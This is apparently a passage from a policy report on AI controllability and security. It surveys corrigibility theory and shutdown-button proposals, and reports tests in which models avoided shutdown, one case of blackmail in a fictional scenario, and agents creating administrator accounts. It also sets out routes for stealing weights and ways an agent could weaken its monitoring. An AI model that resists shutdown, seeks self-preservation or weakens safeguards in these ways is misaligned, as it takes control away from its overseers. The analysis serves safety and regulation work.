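RAND examined some of those methods in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), using a scenario in which an AI has escaped human control and spread around the world. One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics over a wide area. Another is to shut down the global internet. The third is to release a specialised AI that hunts the rogue one or competes with it for computing power. RAND found no option likely to be both effective and safe. A pulse strong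 enough to disable computers would also damage power grids, hospitals and water systems, and might still miss protected data centres. The internet has no central switch, and copies of the AI already running could continue without it. An AI capable of defeating the rogue one might itself be hard to control.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focuses on what has to be in place before an emergency. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Under the paper's proposals, governments would track AI chips and gather them into a limited number of registered data centres, where inspectors could monitor their use and shut them down. Governments would also monitor the factories that make new chips, and restrict the spread of model weights and of research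 that makes AI cheaper to train. There would then be fewer places to search, and cutting the power could again be enough to stop a dangerous AI.

This would be a very large undertaking and would need agreement among the states that make the chips and those that hold them. It would also give whoever ran the registered data centres great power over everyone who depended on AI. But its least ambitious part, a register of chips, would help on its own, because a utility can disconnect the right building only if someone knows where the chips are. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, but not of chips that never leave the United States.

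## What controllability means and whether it can be specified

Controllability means that authorised people can direct, correct, limit and stop a system throughout its use. Without it, a kill switch is of limited use, because an AI could copy itself elsewhere before staff cut the power to its building, or persuade them not to cut it.

### Control, containment and alignment

Controllability is distinct from several other properties that people often confuse with it, because a system can have one of these properties and lack another.

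| Property | Meaning | A system that has it | What that system lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Authorised people can direct, correct, limit and stop the system | An advertising agent that obeys every order but makes false claims to win clicks when nobody gives it one | Alignment |
| Containment | The system can't affect anything outside set boundaries | An agent on an isolated computer that would disable its off switch if it could reach it | Corrigibility |
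| Interruptibility | People can halt the system in mid-task without distorting what it learns | A warehouse robot that stops at the press of a button but can't take on a new task | Controllability |
| Corrigibility | The system is disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators | An obedient assistant with unrestricted access to the internet | Containment |
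| Alignment | The system's goals match what people want | A space probe that carries out its mission perfectly after its radio receiver has failed | Controllability |

Engineers can keep a system stoppable by ensuring that it lacks either the means or the motive to resist shutdown. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, lacks the means. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that it doesn't know people could switch it off and couldn't prevent them, so its goals make no difference. But an agent that browses the web, runs code and writes to people has some means of resisting. A forum post with the same main title, *The shutdown problem*, argues that taking these tools away would make agents less useful. Most of the theory is therefore about ensuring that agents have no motive to resist.

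Aguirre argues that superhuman general AI is inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it. Unpredictability alone doesn't make a system uncontrollable, since anyone at the keyboard can end a chess game against MuZero even though few people could predict its next move. His argument is much stronger for an unpredictable system that can also interfere with anyone trying to stop it.

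### Why an agent might avoid being switched off

Suppose an agent's only goal is to find as many facts as possible. It expects to find 100 by the end of the week, but there is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down halfway, when it has found 50. Its expected total is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If it could disable the off switch in the time it takes to find two facts, its expected total would rise to 98.

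The same calculation applies to an agent that collects stamps or cures diseases, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the agent is running. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

An agent has a similar reason to resist correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent judges a proposed new goal by its current one. Suppose an agent's goal is to find as many facts as possible, and its programmers realise they wanted only *useful* facts and try to change the goal. The agent expects to find fewer facts after the change, so it has a reason to prevent it, even if it understands what the programmers meant.

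But other reasons can outweigh this one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. If the fact-finding agent counted disobedience as a loss of 20 facts, disabling the switch would be worth only 78, and the agent would leave it alone. He adds that a catastrophe would set back most goals, so many agents would have a reason to stop if they were about to cause one. The correction is fair, because the standard argument shows only that shutdown usually sets back the agent's goals. The hard part is then instilling enough respect for people's wishes and confirming that it is there.

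Soares and colleagues doubted that programmers could do this by adding penalties. An agent penalized for deception would still have a reason to look for ways to mislead people that fell outside the penalty's definition of deception.

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that resistance to shutdown is likely. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, then construct a new situation in which most of these goals favour something other than shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because training on familiar cases affects behaviour in similar new ones. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that knowing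 what most possible goals would favour reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

These objections seem right about what is likely. But the Future of Life Institute wants a proof that an AGI will never resist being turned off, and sensible behaviour in most new situations doesn't prove that.

### What counts as resisting

Proving that an agent won't resist shutdown requires a definition of resistance. Counting any action that makes shutdown less likely would be too broad, because an agent that does its job well also makes its users less likely to turn it off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, observes that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. The difference depends partly on human preferences, which are hard to write down.

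A narrower definition could cover only interference with the switch, the power supply and the stop software. That would be much easier to verify, but an agent could satisfy it and still persuade its operators not to use the switch. Obedience to shutdown would also not be enough for controllability, because an agent might stop on command and ignore every other instruction.

### The shutdown button of 2015

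Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it creates new agents or modifies itself.

They then studied a simpler problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. They wanted a utility function that meets five conditions:

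1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Giving the agent a fixed score for shutting down after a press doesn't reliably stop it from trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose its normal work is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains 8 by preventing a press, so it will give up some points to do so. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, and it might do something alarming to make that happen. A score of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the expected value of the normal work changes.

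Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a way to keep the two values equal, called utility indifference. After a press, the agent receives its score for shutting down plus a correction:

f(a) = E[normal score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

Here *a* is the action the agent took earlier, and E is the expected value. The correction gives the agent the same expected score whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent won't give up any expected score to change the probability of a press. The agent still shuts down after a press, because the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

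Utility indifference fails the fourth condition because, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. Suppose it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. With slightly more work, it could make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. It won't do any extra work for this, because the correction compensates it for any loss of score if the machinery fails to halt.

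It also gives the agent an incentive to make its own shutdown depend on bad news. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. Now suppose it can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score given no press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 too, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent would therefore arrange its own shutdown whenever it got bad news, which violates the third condition. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads, which violates the second. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

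Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because the fourth condition conflicts with the fifth. It isn't clear how much normal work an agent should sacrifice to keep other machines obedient. If it sacrificed as much as possible, it might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

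Later work has made some progress. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. No algorithm it reviews meets all of the 2015 criteria, but a variant called causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building disobedient agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal so that it meets every condition except the fourth, and an extension that addresses the fourth.

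### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions without planning to. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more important boxes from outside. Whenever it rains, someone has to stop the robot and bring it in.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for sorting indoors and 1.6 for fetching from outside, but its operators interrupt its trips when it rains, which is half the time. If the robot counts interrupted trips as failures, going outside appears to be worth 0.8, so it learns to stay indoors. The operators' attempt to protect it from the rain has taught it to neglect its more important job.

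Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from the robot's next action, even if people forced that action, so it gets 0.8. Q-learning uses the best available next action, so it gets 1.6 and is unaffected by the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also proved that an ideal learner, too demanding for any real computer, can be made safely interruptible in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

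The proofs concern what the robot learns in the long run, and they require it to keep exploring despite the interruptions. The method, which *Human Control* classes as a variant of utility indifference, has a similar weakness, because a robot that learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to keep its stop button working. Developers also tend to train language models with methods that learn from the actions actually taken, so the Q-learning result doesn't automatically apply to them.

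### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give an agent an incentive to preserve people's ability to stop it. In their off-switch game, a robot aims to satisfy its user's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the user decide.

Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a user who never makes mistakes, the user allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, more than either alternative, so the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

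Real users make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. The limit also depends on the kind of mistake. If the user's only mistakes are approving bad actions, deferring is worth 8 − 4*e*, which is better than acting at once unless the user approves every bad action. If the user's only mistakes are stopping good actions, deferring is worth 8 − 8*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below one half.

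The incentive to defer also weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 98% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so deferring is better only if the user's error rate, e, is below about 4%. If the robot is certain, deferring is never better than acting. This is reasonable when the robot's confidence is justified, but people most need the switch when a robot is confident and wrong.

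### When the robot misunderstands what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of such a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a system can take a risky action that is worth 2 to its user in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The system is supposed to infer from the user's instructions which case it is in. But one system in ten has a sign error in its code and computes +54 instead of the true value, −50.

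The faulty system expects to gain at least 2 in either case. Nothing the user says can make shutting down look better, because an instruction only helps the system decide between +2 and +54. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the action is harmful, so the user loses 50. That is an expected loss of 2.5, more than the 2 that the user can gain at best, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the user does.

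Carey compares this with a system whose code forces it to shut down when told to. The user can ask for a safe action worth 1, which a working system takes. A faulty system starts on the risky action instead, but the user shuts it down without loss, so the average result is 0.9. However, the losses return if a faulty system can bypass the point where the shutdown command works.

He concludes that shutdown should depend on as few assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small verified module, rather than on a complete and accurate model of human values. This is probably the most useful lesson here for a regulator, because engineers can verify a small module like the controller in the water tank example.

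### Three theorems about shutdown

Thornley's 2024 paper proves three theorems about which agents will interfere with a shutdown button. The first assumes that an agent plans at least one step ahead and prefers better chances of getting what it wants. Its preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and must not depend on what other options are available. It also must not care how probability is divided between equally good outcomes, or mind interfering with the button as such. Such an agent will try to prevent a press whenever it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press whenever it prefers the outcome with one.

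The second theorem shows how often an agent will have such a preference. It assumes that preferences are complete, so if the agent doesn't prefer either of two options, it is indifferent between them, and any slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. Suppose an agent finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of them, so it has a preference in at least 30. In most situations, then, it would prefer to be shut down either earlier or later than the operators planned.

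The third theorem is about patience. Suppose an agent prefers finding 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow to finding 6 today and 5 tomorrow. If it also prefers finding 6 today and 5 tomorrow to finding 6 today and being shut down, then it must prefer 5 today and 8 tomorrow to 6 today and shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to keep running tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown, which is unfortunate because patience makes an agent useful.

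Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button would violate one of the first theorem's assumptions. Thornley doubts that this would work reliably, because nobody could confirm that the dislike was strong enough and covered every kind of interference.

Thorstad raises a different objection, that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, which would lead many agents to change their plans. This seems plausible for an agent that roughly understands what people want. But Carey's faulty system receives the same request and still expects to gain at least 2 by carrying on.

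### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent has preferences between lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. When the lengths differ, it chooses at random. People have smaller gaps in their preferences. For example, someone might always prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but choose at random between pistachio and either one.

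With some further conditions, such an agent behaves as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. If the fact-finding agent runs all week, it finds 100 facts, or 98 if it spends time disabling the switch. If someone shuts it down halfway, it finds 50, or 48 if it has spent time on the switch. Disabling the switch means finding fewer facts in either case, so the agent leaves it alone. The proposal's main attraction is that this works even if the agent has a bad goal, such as making paperclips.

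Thornley suggests giving the agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, while preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing a length at random. Thorstad reports that agents trained this way by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) in simple grid worlds learned to be almost perfectly neutral about length while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

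But Thorstad thinks neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses each run length half the time and averages 50.5. The gap grows with the number of coins available. The loss should be small when operators decide how long an agent runs, since nobody wants a delivery-planning agent to extend its own run. It could be serious for a robot that has to protect itself from damage, if the robot treats destruction as just another way for its run to end.

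*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports a similar separation, in which an agent's preferences about its work and about shutdown don't depend on each other. The experiments in grid worlds show that training can produce this behaviour in very simple agents. They are weak evidence that it would survive in a large language model trained on human writing, in which people usually prefer to stay alive.

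### Nayebi's ranked goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) first proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can either shut down for a reward of 0 or tamper with its own reward so that it receives more than twice the normal maximum forever, and some catastrophes earn it a positive reward.

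He therefore replaces the single reward with five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's decision
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The weights are far enough apart that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one. Suppose waiting for approval is worth +100, going ahead without it is worth −100, and the task is worth between −10 and +10. Going ahead without approval lowers the agent's score by 200, and the task can make up at most 20 of that. This works only if the task score has a limit, because otherwise a large enough task reward could outweigh any penalty.

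In a one-round version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent with these scores waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. This holds even when the person and the agent have different information, which can make the original result fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving the person more information can make the agent less willing to wait, because its decision to wait conveys information. Nayebi extends his guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents. If they learn the five scores with small errors, the probability of a violation stays below a calculable limit.

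The theorem applies to an agent that already has the right scores, but developers still have to train a network to produce them. In the one-round version, the limit on failures depends on the largest error across all possible histories, which developers can't establish by testing only a sample. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining problem is whether the training data covers enough cases and whether the network generalises from them. An agent that needs a person's approval for every action also saves its user much less work.

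Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. A corrigible agent might wait for permission to carry out a harmful plan, and people might grant it. Nayebi proves that neither being corrigible nor benefiting people guarantees the other.

He also considers agents that a hacker has altered. Suppose the hacker makes the agent run some program in the background and disobey only if that program finishes. To tell whether the agent will ever disobey, a method would have to tell whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so no method can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will stay corrigible for ever.

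Omohundro's answer to such results, designing systems that can be verified, applies here too, but a requirement that something "never" happen is still awkward to put in a specification. Nayebi proves that an auditor can certify safety over a limited number of steps in a feasible amount of time, and that a developer can demonstrate the result without revealing the system's details. A regulator could therefore require a certificate for a fixed period of operation, and a new one before the agent continues.

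### What a regulator could check now

Until someone can prove that a large neural network will never resist shutdown, a regulator could write a specification for the whole deployed system, including the ordinary software around the model.

Such a specification might begin with a list of commands and a time limit for each. For example, it could require an agent to stop starting new actions within five seconds of an order to pause, list its running sub-agents within a minute, and give up any permission as soon as an authorised person withdraws it. The agent should also accept a new goal in place of an old one. Inspectors would send these commands at random moments, and especially when the agent has nearly finished a task, because its incentive to disobey is strongest then. The 3/n rule gives the number of trials they need. Inspectors should also send forged commands to check that the agent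 rejects them, since an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage.

Limits on scope and permissions are easier to guarantee, because software outside the model can enforce them. Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies and limits each payment to $500. The agent could still spend $50,000 by making a hundred payments, so it needs a daily limit too. If the agent hands work to 20 sub-agents, their combined spending should count toward the same daily limit. A few lines of code can check each payment against these limits before it goes through, and engineers could prove that code correct.

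Ferreira argues that every agent should have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. An inspector could test this by picking a running agent at random, asking who owns it, and asking that person to stop it.

The specification should also forbid unauthorised changes to safeguards. The agent's credentials shouldn't let it alter the stop software, the monitoring, the logs or its own permissions, and any change should need the approval of two people. Inspectors can use remote attestation to check for unapproved changes. The agents that created administrator accounts during the Hugging Face incident would have violated this rule. However, access controls don't prevent an agent from persuading the people who approve changes. A coding agent that drafts the next version of the monitoring software could weaken it, and two tired engineers might approve the change.

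The people in charge also need testing. Nayebi summarises three conditions from Carey and Everitt that together ensure people benefit on average, or at least don't lose: the agent obeys shutdown orders, people give the order whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and immediate shutdown does no harm on average. An inspector could measure the human error rate *e* by mixing harmful proposals into the ones staff review. If staff wrongly approve or reject more than a third of proposals like the one in the off-switch game, human review makes the result worse on average than letting the agent act.

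A system could meet this whole specification and still have a motive to resist. It would therefore fall short of the institute's tier 3, but people would know which commands it obeys and which limits it can't exceed.

### What shutdown tests show

Some models have already interfered with shutdown in tests. According to Thorstad, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reports that the model, placed in a fictional scenario, resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

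Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of trials. When the instructions told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

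These results show that a model can fail to stop when someone expects it to, and that this depends heavily on the wording of its instructions, but they don't show why it happens. The models had orders to finish the problems and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive.

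Thorstad adds that the study covered only one task, in which continuing did no harm, and that one model accounted for most of the problem. He is right that the study provides little evidence about what a model would do if it were about to cause a catastrophe. But a regulator certifies one system at a time, so good results from twelve other models don't justify certifying the thirteenth.

A good test result is also hard to interpret. A model may obey because it recognises the test or because it has no effective way to resist, and *Towards shutdownable agents* considers today's agents too weak to be an immediate threat. Obedience now is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable successor with broader access would behave, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after every significant change to the model or its tools.

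Inspectors should also vary the wording of instructions. The researchers could rewrite theirs until the models complied, but an operator in an emergency may get only one attempt and may phrase the instruction badly. The most relevant figure for a regulator is therefore the failure rate with the least effective wording that an authorised person might reasonably use.

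## What cybersecurity would have to cover

An AI that obeys every authorised person is only as safe as the system that decides who is authorised. A thief can give it orders by stealing an administrator's password, or avoid needing a password by stealing a copy of the weights. The Future of Life Institute put cybersecurity first on its list, but its standards don't specify what a developer has to secure or against whom.

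### What an attacker could go after

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, which means outsiders can't read something; integrity, which means they can't change it; and availability, which means its owners can use it when they need to. An AGI developer would need all three, because different attacks damage different parts of the system.

| Target | What could go wrong | What fails |
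|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief copies them | Every safeguard outside the weights, for that copy |
| Training pipeline | A saboteur adds data or code that teaches the model hidden behaviour | Controllability and refusals, in every official copy |
| Serving systems | An intruder runs the model without its filters and limits | Robustness to malicious use |
| Stop system and its keys | An intruder blocks a stop, or orders one | The kill switch, or every service that depends on the model |
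| Other people's systems | The AI breaks into them | The safety of people who never chose to use it |

Sabotage of the training pipeline is in one way worse than theft, because the developer itself then distributes the damaged model. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the most heavily defended AI laboratories, would require them to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious data from a sophisticated attacker.

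### Why theft undoes the other three requirements

Most of the safeguards that a regulator could check today are outside the model. The stop system controls the inference engines, ordinary code enforces spending limits, and filters check requests and answers. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without these safeguards.

A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it on his own machines, where no stop order reaches it. If the developer made the model corrigible for safety, it now accepts the criminal's corrections, which makes it more useful to him. He can also retrain it until it stops refusing. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". The same is true of a stolen model, except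 that only the thief has it. The model would still lack any knowledge that the developer left out of training, but the thief could add it.

Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and less than half a cent for each thousand tokens it processes. At that price, a thief with $1 million could process 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. The developer can't take back a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

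### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then sorted attacking operations by their resources into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs |
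| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

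The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3. An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

The definitions of the security levels are weaker than the table suggests. A system at SL1 to SL4 would "likely" thwart the attackers specified for its level, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND attaches no probabilities to these words, and the likelihood of a break-in grows with the number of attempts. If a country's standard operation has a 5% chance of success against a laboratory, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten such operations succeeds. RAND estimates that the leading nations can each run more than 100 a year, though not all against the same target.

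RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A regulator who certified a laboratory at SL5 would therefore be relying on contested expert judgement, which falls far short of the proof the institute wants.

The levels also cover only the confidentiality of the weights. RAND deliberately left out sabotage, attacks on availability and misuse through the ordinary interface. A laboratory could reach SL5 and still have a kill switch that an intruder can disable.

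### How to make weights hard to steal

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of selling them, giving in to blackmail or falling for a trick. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is then 63% if 1,000 people have access and 3% if 30 do. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

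Better interfaces make this dispute less important. Researchers usually need to run the model or measure something inside it, and rarely need to read the whole weights file. If they can access the weights only through a small program that answers particular requests, hundreds of people can work with the model without being able to copy it.

Two-person authorisation protects the few operations that do expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. This is more reliable than a written rule, which one person with administrator access could ignore.

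Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who controls the server can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and vendors generally don't claim that their products withstand physical attacks.

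### A terabyte through a narrow exit

The size of a model's weights is one natural defence against theft. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need ten days if hardware on the outgoing connection limited transfers to 100 gigabytes a day.

Ten days gives the defenders repeated chances to catch him. If monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, independently of the other days, it has an 89% chance of detecting it before he finishes. A daily chance of 26% raises this to 95%. A thief who uses only a hundredth of the allowance is harder to detect, but he needs 1,000 days, by which time the model will probably be out of date.

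But noticing the theft late is of little use. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and in that time this thief would copy 900 of the 1,000 gigabytes.

An inspector should check the assumptions behind this calculation. The limit has to cover all exits combined, because five exits with 100 gigabytes each would let the file out in two days. It also has to be based on the smallest useful copy of the model. Engineers often shrink models by storing each weight less precisely, and a copy a quarter of the size would leave in two and a half days.

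The limit must also leave room for legitimate work, which RAND's experts argued about most heatedly. Plain text takes about four bytes per token, so 100 gigabytes a day is 25 billion tokens, enough for 10 million users who each read 2,500 tokens a day. A service with 500 million such users would need five terabytes a day, and a thief using all of that capacity could take the weights in under five hours. Data limits therefore suit a model used inside a laboratory much better than a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this by assuming that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and by requiring other controls where they aren't.

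### Copying a model without its weights

An attacker can also get much of a model's ability from its answers. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is common and often legitimate. But a rival can also do it without permission, using answers that the data limit is meant to let through. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused China-based AI companies of doing this to US frontier models.

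The copy has the same safety problem as stolen weights, because it can inherit a capability without the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* focuses on the model's private reasoning, which contains steps the final answer leaves out and is especially valuable for training. In OpenAI's own tests, attackers recovered this reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. A rival can still train on the final answers, which customers have paid to see.

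Research secrets are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extended the scale in July 2026, notes that someone can pass on an important idea in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen. An engineer can also remember a formula, so limiting outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day does not prevent such leaks. The report lists 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five security levels matched to the same attacker classes.

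### How secure are the laboratories now?

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo, who led RAND's work on the weights, has since proposed a national programme to get there in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He now also warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. This is a problem for any fixed standard, because a laboratory that could stop a criminal gang in 2024 may not be able to stop it once the gang has a good hacking model.

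The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft, wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It describes a network with no outside connections. The weights sit inside it in "weight enclaves", each within a single facility and with even tighter limits. Anything too large for an enclave's data limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

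This would be expensive. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites would have to exchange data by courier. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

Anthropic has made one of the clearer public claims about security. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 security standard for the release of Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company defined that standard as covering criminal groups and most insiders but not states that target Anthropic specifically, which is closer to SL3 than to SL4. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for published risk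 reports and external review of them.

In August 2026, OpenAI moved Astra to more secure environments, restricted network access and strengthened the encryption of weights, according to SecurityBrief Asia. These measures are sensible, but a regulator can't tell from a list of controls which attackers they would stop.

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force could give only a personal estimate of where the laboratories stood on RAND's scale, because none of them had published its position. The speaker added that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

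Some of the more detailed public evidence comes from employees. Five people told reporters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about lax security since before ChatGPT launched, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and they allege that he also used the company's internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the newspaper's sources said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Former employees may have grievances, but the charges,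 if true, fit their account better than the company's, because an engineer shouldn't have been able to look up executives' travel plans.

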